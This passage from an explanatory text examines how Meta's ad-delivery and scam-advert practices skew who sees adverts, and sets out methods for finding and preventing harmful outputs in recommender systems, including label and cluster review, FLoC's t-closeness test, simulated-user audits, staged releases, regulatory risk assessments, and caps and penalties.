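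Imana and colleagues point out two other gaps. The settlement counts impressions, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives every advert the same weight, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions, so a platform could meet an 81% target by correcting only the smaller adverts, leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers show that the terms permit this but have no evidence that Meta does it.

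They also tested the system itself in 36 pairs of identical adverts, for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing to turn the system on. In the 18 pairs used to measure racial variance, it was always above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the other 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

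This test is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging across the adverts that ran with the system on, and those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The test is therefore good evidence that the system made delivery more consistent, but weaker evidence that it reached the right target.

With the system on, however, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw less of it, so levelling down happened in practice as well as in theory.

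Meta's voluntary extension of the system to employment and credit adverts seemed weaker. The hair-product advert's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black when the advert was labelled as housing, but still 55–60% Black when it was labelled as employment or credit. This comparison covers only one advert, but it suggests that Meta applied looser standards to the categories for which the settlement set none.

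### Dividing the budget instead

Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with a simple alternative, in which they divided a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. For the same money, the separate campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Platforms don't let American advertisers target housing, job or credit adverts by demographic group, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them.

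Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a similar method on Google Search with a state agency advertising help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, a campaign set to maximise clicks delivered 55% of its impressions to men, counting only users whose gender Google had inferred. An otherwise identical campaign set to maximise another reasonable proxy, conversions (further clicks on the agency's website), delivered 48.6% to men.

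The study doesn't show how much of the skew Google's software caused. Search adverts appear only when someone searches for a relevant term, and more men than women may have searched for business advice. The researchers didn't run a paired advert that would have separated the two explanations.

Dividing the budget between men and women reduced the men's share of impressions from 55% to 52.2% in the clicks campaign, but it excluded everyone whose gender Google didn't know. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Google doesn't let advertisers target them separately, so Corpus and Koenecke added them to the campaigns for men and for women in turn. This cost less than targeting by gender alone, but the men's share was 54.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Both versions cost more per impression than the original campaign.

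### Scam adverts on Meta

The people most likely to click on a scam advert are those who most need protection from it. In November 2025, a Reuters investigation, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, described internal Meta documents about scam advertising. According to the documents, users who click on a scam advert are likely to see more of them, because Meta's software tries to match adverts to users' interests. This feedback loop resembles those in feeds, but each repetition gives a criminal another chance to take the user's money.

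The documents contain several estimates of the problem's size:

- Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods.
- It earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam adverts, which show clear signs of fraud.
- Its platforms showed users about 15 billion of these higher-risk adverts a day.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, and said that Meta had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to reveal. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The 10% estimate and Stone's figures all come from Meta, and outsiders can't check them.

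Much of the fraud came from advertisers that Meta's systems had already flagged. The company banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. If 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, this rule allows about 90 fraudulent advertisers to continue in order to avoid banning about ten honest businesses.

Meta made suspected scammers below that threshold pay more to win an auction, a practice called "penalty bids" in the documents. Stone said that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. The penalties therefore probably reduced the number of scam adverts, but they may not protect the people most at risk.

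To see why, suppose a scammer bids 100 cents per click, with the same quality score and rivals as the warehouse originally had. An ordinary user has a 2% chance of clicking, and someone who has clicked on such adverts before has a 4% chance. The advert is worth 2.5 cents for the ordinary user, so it wins half of those auctions, and 4.5 cents for the previous clicker, so it wins all of them. Now suppose the penalty makes the bid count for half as much. The values fall to 1.5 and 2.5 cents. The ordinary user no longer sees the advert, but the previous clicker still sees it half the time. Reuters doesn't give the penalty's formula, so this example shows only what could happen if predicted clicks still count in the scammer's favour.

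Revenue also influenced how strictly Meta acted against advertisers. In a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million over half a year. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

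A follow-up investigation in December 2025 suggests that faster progress was possible. In 2024 Meta calculated that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

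Reuters doesn't report how many more scam adverts a user sees after clicking on one, or how many users lose money as a result. Meta could measure the increase in scam adverts by ignoring such clicks for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing the adverts they see with everyone else's.

Users who sued Meta over scam adverts have had setbacks in 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over fraudsters' adverts on Facebook. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* says a California judge dismissed a proposed class action over investment schemes, holding that federal securities law barred the investors' state claims. That ruling doesn't decide whether Meta's software steered the schemes towards likely victims.

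Other claims continue. In July, users told a federal appeals court that Meta can keep scammers off Facebook (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). In September, Meta argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Even if no platform can block every scam, Meta could stop showing people more suspected scam ads because they clicked on one.

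## Finding harmful outputs before release

Outsiders found many of the faults in advertising and recommendation systems, often with little effort. Reporters found "Jew hater" by typing it into Facebook's search box, and researchers came across YouTube's grouping of family videos by accident. A company can examine its own categories, clusters and predictions before users or advertisers see them, so it should be able to find many such faults itself. A sensible team starts with checks that expose nobody to harm, such as reading category names, and leaves tests on real users until last.

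### Reading the labels

The team first lists every label the system can show to an advertiser or user. In The Atlantic's *Could Facebook Have Caught Its 'Jew Hater' Ad Targeting?* (2017), Aaron Rieke of Upturn argued that Facebook could have caught the "Jew hater" category this way, because checking a finite list is far easier than monitoring everything users post. Software would first have to narrow down a list as long as Facebook's, which had more than 3 million entries.

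The list should also include labels that appear only as suggestions alongside harmless ones, such as "National Socialist black metal," which Facebook's tool offered to a musician.

A word list is the easiest screen to use. It would flag "Nazi Party" and "Ku-Klux-Klan", along with some labels that a museum might want. But ProPublica saw Facebook display "Jew hater" as "Antysemityzm", which an English word list would miss. Even a short list would have helped in a case recounted by The Atlantic. Solid Gold Bomb, a T-shirt company, used software to generate more than 10 million possible designs, and in 2013 people noticed one on Amazon with the phrase "keep calm and rape". Amazon closed Solid Gold Bomb's accounts, and the company's business collapsed.

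A classifier trained on examples can also catch misspellings and hateful phrases that contain no banned word. But because harmful labels are rare, its false alarms can far outnumber the harmful labels it catches. Suppose 300 of 3 million labels are hateful, and the classifier catches 95% of them but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch 285 hateful labels, miss 15, and flag about 30,000 harmless ones. At ten seconds per label, people could review everything it flagged in about 84 hours of work.

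A language model can shorten that work or read the whole list. It can translate a label, recognise many coded phrases and explain how an advertiser might misuse them, though it may miss very recent slang. People still have to decide about labels with both good and bad uses, such as "white genocide conspiracy theory", and they should consider the worst plausible advertiser as well as the most likely one.

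Comparing two independent screens can help estimate how many harmful outputs both missed. Suppose a language model finds 50 hateful labels in a sample, a person finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The person found 30 of the model's 50, or 60%. If the person also found 60% of all the hateful labels, there are about 67 in total. The two screens found 60 between them, so they missed about seven. The number missed is probably higher, because a person is more likely to miss a phrase that was obscure enough for the model to miss.

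### Reading the clusters

Clusters may have no names, so reviewers have to look at their contents. The central members, whose embeddings are closest to the cluster's average, show its main theme. The marginal members, which only just belong, show what else the software has included. For example, a cluster might have betting tipsters at its centre and a support group for gamblers at its edge.

By looking through the items in a cluster, a reviewer can find a harmful theme or an unfortunate mixture, but not an unsuitable audience. For example, every video in a cluster of family swimming videos would look innocent. The reviewer also needs to see which users would get recommendations from the cluster and what else those users watch.

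X's SimClusters had about 145,000 communities, too many to review one by one. A team could first check suspicious communities, such as those containing accounts that moderators have banned, then check a random sample of all communities to estimate the total number of faults.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen clusters, at five minutes each, and find no fault after 250 hours of work. If a fraction p of all clusters is faulty, the chance of this happening is about:

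(1 − p)^3000

The chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so at 95% confidence, up to about 145 of the 145,000 clusters could still be faulty. To lower that limit to ten, the reviewers would have to read about 37,500 clusters without finding a fault. The calculation also assumes that they recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the limit after 3,000 clusters doubles to about 290.

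### Google's test for sensitive groups

Software can check every cluster for one kind of fault, a concentration of people who share a sensitive trait. Google did this in 2021 during a trial of FLoC, a Chrome browser system that grouped people into cohorts by the websites they visited. Advertisers could target a cohort without tracking each person across websites.

Chromium's *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, Google's account of the trial, describes how the company grouped people by browsing history. The browser turned the websites a person had visited in the past week into a string of 50 ones and zeros, so that people with similar histories tended to get similar strings. Google split everyone into two groups by the first digit, split each group by the next digit, and continued as long as both halves had at least 2,000 users whose data it could count. This unsupervised clustering produced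 33,872 cohorts.

Google then tested the cohorts for t-closeness, a privacy standard under which a sensitive trait must be about as common in each group as in the whole population. Berke and Calacci (2022), in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, set out the rule. Google blocked a cohort if, for any sensitive category of website:

rate in the cohort − rate among all users > t

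Google set t to 0.1, or ten percentage points. Its sensitive categories included medical, religious, political and adult websites.

Suppose 2% of all users visit websites about addiction, but 15% of one cohort do. The gap is 13 points, so Google blocks the cohort, and the browser no longer tells websites who belongs to it. Other cases are less intuitive:

| Rate among all users | Rate in the cohort | Gap | Lift | Result |
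|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 13 points | 7.5 | Blocked |
| 2% | 11% | 9 points | 5.5 | Allowed |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7.9 points | 80 | Allowed |
| 40% | 51% | 11 points | 1.3 | Blocked |

Because the rule uses the gap rather than the lift, it can miss large relative differences in rare traits. An interest in a rare disease can be 80 times as common in a cohort as elsewhere without breaking the limit. A limit on lift would catch this but cause false alarms in small clusters. In a cluster of 138 people, one person with a trait found in one user in 1,000 gives a lift of about seven. A team could avoid these false alarms by blocking a cluster only if it has a high lift and at least, say, ten people with the trait.

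Google blocked 792 cohorts, about 2.3% of the total. A smaller t, the allowed gap, protects more people but leaves advertisers with fewer cohorts. Digiday, a trade publication, reported that Google wanted to block as few sensitive cohorts as possible while still strongly protecting privacy.

The test itself also intrudes on users' privacy. Google could count visits to sensitive websites because some users had synced their browsing history with its servers. To test for users' own traits, it would need to know those traits. The digital-rights group EFF warned that this would require massive audits using data about people's race, religion, health and finances. A company can reduce the intrusion by testing on volunteers, but volunteers may differ from other users.

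Google didn't report testing for race or income, so Berke and Calacci tested for both. They used browsing histories from more than 90,000 American devices, whose owners had agreed to share them and had stated their household's race and income. They ran Google's clustering method on 520 samples and found that racial and income groups were no more concentrated in the cohorts than chance would produce, even though the groups visited different websites.

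The comparison with chance is important because some clusters in a large set will look unusual by chance. If 40% of users have a trait and software randomly assigns users to 145,000 clusters of 138 people, about 1,000 clusters will exceed the ten-point limit.

This result is only mildly reassuring. Because the samples were small, Berke and Calacci used cohorts of at least 30 devices instead of the 2,000 users Google had required. They also suggest that FLoC may have been bad at grouping people by their browsing, in which case a better method could expose race or income. A cohort could also pass the test and still threaten privacy. People's cohorts changed from week to week, and after four weeks their sequence of cohorts was unique for more than 95% of the samples, so trackers could have used it to identify people.

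*Privacy analysis of FLoC*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, points out further gaps. The list of sensitive categories may be incomplete, or people may disagree about it. Innocuous websites can also reveal sensitive facts. For example, a visit to a wig shop's website might reveal that the visitor has cancer. A cohort's average can also hide a high rate in one part of the cohort. Suppose a cohort has 900 English speakers, 2% of whom visit websites about addiction, and 100 French speakers, 40% of whom do. The overall rate is 5.8%, so the cohort passes, but an advertiser who targets its French speakers will reach many people who visit those websites.

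What counts as sensitive also depends on where people live. Revealing an interest in gay bars is dangerous in some countries and unremarkable in others. *Early design review for the FLoC API*, by W3C TAG, a group that reviews proposed web standards, asked whether the categories should vary by region. It also asked for a lasting public record of them that didn't depend on a single company. Google abandoned FLoC in early 2022.

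### Results for the people most at risk

Averages can hide harm to a small group, so a team should report each result separately for the people it has most reason to worry about, such as teenagers or people who have searched for help with gambling or self-harm. For example, a new ranking might raise dieting videos from 2% to 2.2% of everything a platform shows. The whole increase could come from the 1% of users with a history of eating disorders, if dieting videos went from 10% to 30% of what they see. Meta's 2019 figures on Instagram were alarming only because staff had separated suspected predators from other adults.

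Breaking down results by user group can also change the conclusion. *Auditing the audits* simulated a service like Twitter for 6,363 French accounts. Averaged over all users, the ranking could appear to favour politicians of the mainstream right over those of the mainstream left. When the researchers grouped users by political leaning, they found that the ranking favoured whatever matched each user's own.

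To detect harm to a small group, a test needs to recruit its members deliberately. Suppose a new ranking doubles the rate of some harm in a risk group from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a test needs about 2,300 members of the group on the new ranking and the same number on the old one. If the group makes up 1% of users, a test that picks users at random needs about 230,000 on each ranking. A team that tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about two false alarms, but checking them is much better than missing a real harm.

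Public data allows a rough version of this test without exposing anybody. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, combined almost 23 million film ratings with 137 kinds of content warning from the website Does the Dog Die?, where viewers vote on whether a film shows things like animal deaths or sexual assault. They did the same for fan fiction, with warnings that include suicide and self-harm. For each user and warning, they calculated:

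amplification = (share of recommendations with the warning / share of the user's history with it) − 1

If 5% of the films someone has watched involve suicide and 8% of their recommendations do, the amplification is 60%. Simple personalised recommenders amplified the warnings less than random picks or a list of popular titles did. But these recommenders were much weaker than commercial ones. Only about two in 1,000 of the personalised top-ten film suggestions matched films the user had rated highly and the researchers had held back for testing.

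Using a person's history as the baseline can also hide harm. If their feed has already become 81% sad videos, their history will be full of them, so another batch with the same share scores zero. A team should also compare recommendations with what the person saw when they first joined, or with what similar people see.

### Artificial accounts

The team can next test the system from a user's perspective with a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what the system shows those accounts. Outsiders can do this only after release, but a company can audit an unreleased version.

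*AI Auditology D2.1 Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, explains how to turn a question into such a test. A researcher might ask whether YouTube's search shows false claims about vaccines more often to some age groups than to others. She chooses user profiles that match the platform's real population and decides what each one will search for, watch and skip. Software then translates these choices into a script for that platform. A team testing a new feed might simulate a 13-year-old user who lingers on dieting videos and count how many more of them the feed recommends.

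Running accounts in pairs helps isolate the effect of one behaviour. In early 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues had pairs of new accounts scroll through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). In one test, one account liked certain videos and its partner didn't. Pairs that behaved identically showed how much two feeds differ by chance.

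Researchers spent about nine person-months trying to repeat audits of TikTok's recommender from several years earlier, and their findings differed. Watching a video had become the strongest influence on later recommendations, whereas one of the earlier audits had ranked following an account highest. But records they obtained from TikTok under EU data-protection law suggested that the recommender had ignored some of their accounts' likes and follows. Auditors can therefore conclude that a behaviour has no effect when the platform never registered it. Small changes to the accounts' interests, or a different way of measuring the results, could also change the findings.

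A company can check its own logs to see whether a like registered, but it still has to make its test accounts behave realistically. *Auditing the audits* describes two Twitter audits, one with accounts that viewed at least 15 tweets per session and one with accounts that viewed 50. In sessions recorded from real volunteers, the median was 30. According to the study, auditors need to set both session length and the number of followed accounts realistically, because both affect the results.

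Artificial accounts are good at finding obvious failures, such as a feed that shows a new teenage account videos about self-harm within an hour. They are much worse at showing what would happen next to a real user, because the script running the account doesn't become upset, bored or unable to stop.

### Users simulated by language models

A language model can simulate users in place of a script. The team gives the model a description of a person and their past choices, and the model predicts what that person would click on and when they would leave.

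In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform. They created a simulated user for each real participant from only the data available before the experiment, then predicted how many pages people would view under each version. Their simulator's predictions matched the real results better than those of three other simulators. They also used it to choose the settings of a real recommender, and the share of items people viewed rose from 52% to 59%.

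Simulated users may therefore help a company increase engagement, but this doesn't show that they can predict distress. They were also less reliable at predicting individual choices. When the real person had chosen one in ten of the items offered, the simulated users picked out only 29% to 38% of those chosen items. A simulated teenager might scroll past most of the videos that would hold the real teenager's attention. Bougie and colleagues warn that their simulator may miss rare events and sudden changes in taste, and that language models may represent some groups of people poorly. They recommend using it alongside feedback from real people.

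Heavy users are especially hard to simulate. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told the model to make simulated light users highly active without changing their tastes. The simulated users began to accept items that didn't suit them. Even when nine out of ten films on offer were poor matches, one simulator's average satisfaction score rose from 3.1 to 6.5. In the real data, more active users gave lower ratings on average.

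This error could hide the harm a safety team is looking for. If someone keeps scrolling through videos that make them miserable, the simulator may record them as satisfied. Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model information about how well a typical page matches the person's tastes, and by making the simulated user leave after two poor pages in a row. The exit rule suits a film catalogue, but a person who can't stop scrolling might not leave after two poor pages.

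Simulators are more useful for finding problems than for certifying that there are none. *SR-Agent* (2026), a system for online shops, uses a language model to review a list of recommendations from the customer's point of view and report specific faults with evidence, instead of giving one overall score. A safety team could use the same approach to look for harmful outputs, such as loan adverts shown to someone who has been reading about bankruptcy. A person can check each report, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss. A clean result is weak evidence that there are no problems, because the simulator may miss something a real person would notice.

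### Why tests on past data miss feedback loops

Companies often test a new recommender on logs from the old one by checking how well it predicts what people clicked on. These logs contain responses only to what the old system showed. The new system might show a video that Mia, the user who finished sad videos slightly more often than others, has never seen. The company can't tell from the logs how she would have responded or how her response would have changed the next batch.

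In the earlier example, sad videos went from 10% to 12% of Mia's feed in the first round and reached 81% after 20 rounds. A test that calculates one new feed from her old history would show only the two-point rise, and the system would probably pass. *Auditing the audits* has the same limitation because it treats each session as independent of the last.

A team can simulate all 20 rounds, but the feedback loop amplifies small errors. If the simulator assumes that Mia finishes 55% of the sad videos instead of 60%, it predicts that they will make up 43% of her feed after 20 rounds, about half the true figure. The team can only learn which response is right from real people, so it should run the simulation with a range of plausible responses and look at the worst results as well as the average.

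### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a small random share of users, compares them with everyone else, and expands the release only if the results are acceptable. It needs to measure harm as well as engagement. For account suggestions, it could count how often the system suggests children's accounts to suspicious adults. For a feed, it could measure how much of each person's viewing concerns a single distressing subject. For advertising, it could run paired adverts like those that exposed Facebook's skewed delivery. The company should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because once it sees engagement rise, it will be tempted to explain away a rise in harm.

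Small rollout stages will usually miss rare injuries. Suppose a new version seriously injures one user in 100,000, which would be 1,000 people on a platform with 100 million users. A first stage with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of producing no such injury. A stage with a million users would produce about ten, but the team could respond only after those people had been hurt. Measuring exposure, such as the number of dangerous suggestions, is better because exposure is far more common than injury and the team can act on it sooner.

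Some harms take months to develop, so the company also needs to keep a holdout group of users on the older version for a long time. Twitter kept one for several years in an experiment with nearly two million users. A long holdout can show whether the feed gradually offers a narrower range of content and whether people sleep worse or eventually leave.

The comparison works only if the holdout is separate. If engineers keep training the old version on data from all users, the new version's effects will change the old one too. Harm to other people can also cross between the groups. Suppose half the men on a platform get a new system that is better at finding young gymnasts. The girls will attract more unwanted followers whichever group they are in, so comparing girls in the two groups would show no difference. The team could instead compare which girls the system suggests to men in each group,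 or release the new version in only some regions.

Holdouts can also endanger their members when the change is a protection, like the limits on repetition that TikTok withheld from its holdout group. If a company has good reason to think a measure prevents serious harm, it should keep the holdout small, end it as soon as the result is clear, and exclude people it knows to be vulnerable. The company will learn less about how the measure affects those people, but they will still be protected by it.

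### When the law requires a risk assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of this work before release. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess serious risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider recommender systems and the systems that select adverts. The risks include harm to children and to people's physical and mental well-being.

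Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers many smaller services too. A service where users can encounter one another's posts must assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its design or operation. If children are likely to use it, the service must also assess the change's effects on them, consider different age groups separately, and take its algorithms into account. Ofcom, the regulator, recommends in its code of practice that when riskier services test recommender changes on users, they also measure whether those changes would expose people to more illegal content.

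Neither law specifies the tests a company must run, such as how many clusters to read or how long to keep a holdout. It can also be unclear when the duty applies. Replacing a chronological feed with a ranked one is surely a significant change in Britain and probably a critical one in the EU. It is less clear whether raising the value of a like from 0.5 to 0.708, as X did in 2026, counts as either.

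The public sees only part of the results. The largest EU platforms must publish their assessments along with yearly reports by independent auditors, but may remove confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024, more than a year after the first assessments were due. In Britain, only services in the Act's top category must publish anything, and a summary is enough.

The published documents describe companies' procedures in more detail than their test results. TikTok's 2025 assessment, for example, left out how much repetition its software allows. An auditor's positive opinion means a company met its legal duties, but the feed may still be harmful. Mosnar and colleagues argue that regulators also need repeatable audits to be able to demand a change and then check that the company has made it.

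Both laws tie the assessment to a change the company decides to make. But recommenders also change when they retrain on new data, so a cluster that was harmless in March may contain a network of abusers by June, even if no engineer has changed the design. To catch this, a team has to repeat the label and cluster checks after each retraining, even if no law requires it.

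## Preventing harmful outputs: limits, exclusions and changed objectives

After a team finds a harmful output, it can change the data the system receives, the groups the system forms, the items it may show or the quantity it maximises. Removing a data field or banning a type of suggestion is easy to check, but prevents only harms that somebody foresaw. A better objective can prevent more harms, but is harder to get right because it is also a proxy.

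### Removing inputs

Deleting a field works well when the harm comes directly from that field, as with the free-text profile fields behind Facebook's "Jew hater" category. It works badly for gender or race, because the system can infer both from people's behaviour.

A platform can also stop using a prediction to rank posts on certain subjects. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher on the basis of predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at their workshop also used a modified ranking for political and health posts. This removes the reward for starting a political argument without anyone having to judge whether a post is true or hateful. But the software still has to recognise which posts are political, and a post that insults a neighbour would still rank higher if it were expected to draw angry replies.

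### Approved lists, minimum sizes and withheld clusters

A blocked list lets advertisers use any category the platform hasn't banned, including those nobody has reviewed. An approved list limits them to categories the platform has accepted. Soon after Facebook removed the hateful categories ProPublica had named, Slate found 18 more. An approved list would have kept all 18 unavailable until someone reviewed them.

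Facebook in effect switched to a list of approved terms when it restored about 5,000 common ones. The drawback is that honest advertisers with unusual audiences have to request a category and wait. Reviewers also make mistakes, as when Facebook's reviewers approved "white genocide conspiracy theory".

Minimum audience sizes make it harder to single out individuals, but they can't replace reading the category labels. Facebook set a minimum only for the combined audience, but even if it had required 1,000 members in each category, advertisers could still have selected "Jew hater".

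The minimum audience size also has to hold after an advertiser combines groups. If 50,000 users are interested in diabetes and 8,000 live in a certain town, only 12 people may be in both groups, and the platform should apply the minimum to those 12. Exclusions are harder to control, because an advertiser could run one campaign for 5,000 people and another for the same people minus one. Both audiences are large enough, but the difference between their results could reveal what that one person did. To prevent this, the platform could reject audiences nearly identical to earlier ones, or report only rounded results.

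For clusters without names, the equivalent of an approved list is to withhold each cluster from recommendations until someone has reviewed it. At five minutes each, reviewing all 145,000 of X's communities would take about 12,000 hours, but a team could withhold only those that changed substantially in the latest training. If 2% changed, reviewing those 2,900 clusters would take about 240 hours. In the meantime, the software could recommend posts from accounts people already follow. The delay would slow the spread of new interests, such as a new craft or a protest movement.

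Exclusion can also hide support from people who need it. Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul*, reports that Facebook clamped down on Groups, its forums for like-minded users, after its own research linked American groups to extreme partisanship and calls for violence. Groups can also bring together people recovering from an addiction or an eating disorder. If a platform stops recommending every group about eating disorders, it hides the recovery groups too, and people who don't know they exist won't search for them. The platform could make exceptions for groups run by established charities, but small informal groups would still be hidden.

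### Bars, caps and variety

A hard bar forbids a whole class of suggestions, however high they score. New Mexico's court order, for example, bars Instagram from suggesting a child's account to an adult who isn't already connected to the child. This kind of rule suits cases where the possible harm is severe and users lose little. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that "a narrow scope works". It said that reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible, but improving people's general well-being is much harder.

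A cap on how much of one kind of content a person sees depends on a classifier that recognises the content, so it protects some users better than others. Suppose sad videos would make up 40 of every 100 in a feed, and the platform allows at most 15 that its classifier recognises. In English, the classifier recognises 90% of them, or 36. The platform replaces 21 of those with other videos, leaving 15, but the classifier misses four, so the user sees 19. In Hungarian, the classifier recognises only 60%, or 24. The platform replaces nine and the classifier misses 16, so the user sees 31, even though the platform could truthfully report that it enforces the same cap in both languages.

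Classifiers make mistakes even in a single language. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag conspiratorial or extreme YouTube videos. The model found 88% of the videos that human reviewers had identified, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. The reviewers often disagreed, and an adjudicator settled the labels. A platform should therefore measure errors separately for each language and group, and collect more labelled examples where its classifier does badly.

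Platforms can also aim a cap at the people who see harmful content most often. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that was meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average across all users.

Some adults will object that a platform has no right to limit sad films. That objection is strong when the only person at risk is an adult who deliberately asked for them, and the platform could let that person lift the cap. It is weak when the user is a child or has asked for help to stop watching. It doesn't apply to the ban on suggesting children's accounts, which protects someone other than the user.

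Variety rules specify what a feed should contain as well as what it shouldn't. According to Social Media Today, Pinterest first predicts actions such as saving a picture, then uses a separate step to choose the best mixture for the whole feed. Pinterest considers variety important for engagement, so its rule may not reduce engagement.

Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, let a publisher set a target share for each category of news. Their method multiplies the predicted chance that a reader will choose an article by a correction:

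new score = P(reader chooses article) × target share / current share

Suppose the software's recommendations would be 40% sport and 5% opinion, but the editors want 20% sport and 10% opinion. The software halves the scores of sports articles and doubles those of opinion pieces. A keen sports fan might have a 6% chance of choosing a match report and a 1% chance of choosing an editorial. The adjusted scores are 3% and 2%, so the match report still comes first. For a reader whose chances are 3% and 1%, the scores become 1.5% and 2%, so the editorial comes first.

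In offline tests on logs from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, moving recommendations towards the editors' own mixture of articles slightly improved predictions of what readers would click, while moving them towards equal shares for every category made the predictions worse. Individual lists still matched the editors' mixture poorly. The average mismatch fell only from 3.80 to 3.42, where zero is a perfect match, while an older method that builds each list to fit the target reached 0.50. Category targets also don't distinguish a responsible crime report from a lurid one.

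### A penalty or a limit

A team can include harm in the objective in two ways. Let E be the expected engagement with a feed and H the estimated harm. With a penalty, the software maximises:

E − λH

Here λ is a weight that the company chooses. With a limit, it maximises E among the feeds for which:

H ≤ h

Suppose H counts distressing posts per thousand, the limit is 5, and the software can choose among three feeds:

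| Feed | Engagement | Harm | Score with λ = 2 | Score with λ = 3 | Score with a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 80 | 70 | Not allowed |
| B | 80 | 5 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| C | 75 | 1 | 73 | 72 | 75 |

The software chooses A when the weight is 2, C when the weight is 3, and B when the limit applies. No weight alone would make it choose B, because A beats B at any weight below 4 and C beats B at any weight above 1.25.

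With a penalty, enough engagement can outweigh any amount of harm. If A's engagement rose to 130, the software would choose A even with a weight of 3, although A would be no safer. A limit prevents this, but differences in harm below the limit don't affect the choice, so the software chooses B over C for five extra points of engagement, even though B causes five times the harm. A company can combine the two methods. With a weight of 3 and a limit of 5, the software would choose C.

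Both methods depend on the estimate of H. If the software detects only half the distressing posts, A appears to have a harm of 5 and falls within the limit. H may also be an average that hides how dangerous the feed is for a few people, so a company needs separate limits for the groups most at risk.

A penalty can fail even when the software never recommends anything harmful. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a user who either accepts a recommendation or looks for something else, possibly on another site. If c is the chance of accepting and q is the chance that something the user finds alone is harmful, the objective is:

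c − λ × (1 − c) × q

If q is fixed, this rises with c whatever the weight, so the penalty makes no difference and the software recommends whatever people are most likely to click.

But recommendations can change tastes, and so change q. Suppose a violent thriller has an 80% chance of acceptance and a comedy 75%, with q at 10% and a weight of 2. The thriller scores 0.80 − 2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.76 and the comedy 0.70, so the software recommends thrillers. Now suppose watching many thrillers gradually raises q to 30%, while watching comedies lowers it to 5%. The long-term scores are 0.68 for thrillers and about 0.73 for comedies, so the software should have chosen comedies.

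Chee and colleagues tested a recommendation method that accounts for changing tastes, using real film ratings but simulated users. They counted a film as harmful if parents' guides rated it severe in a category such as violence. For action films, their method had an 81% chance of a click and a 5.5% chance of harm, compared with 78% and 7.1% for a method that treated tastes as fixed. The software had exact information about how its simulated users' tastes would change, which no company has about real people.

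### Asking people what they value

A platform can ask some users about individual posts and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, instead of estimating harm. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. When Meta's previous rules identified a match, they were right about 48% of the time, compared with about 63% for the new model. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

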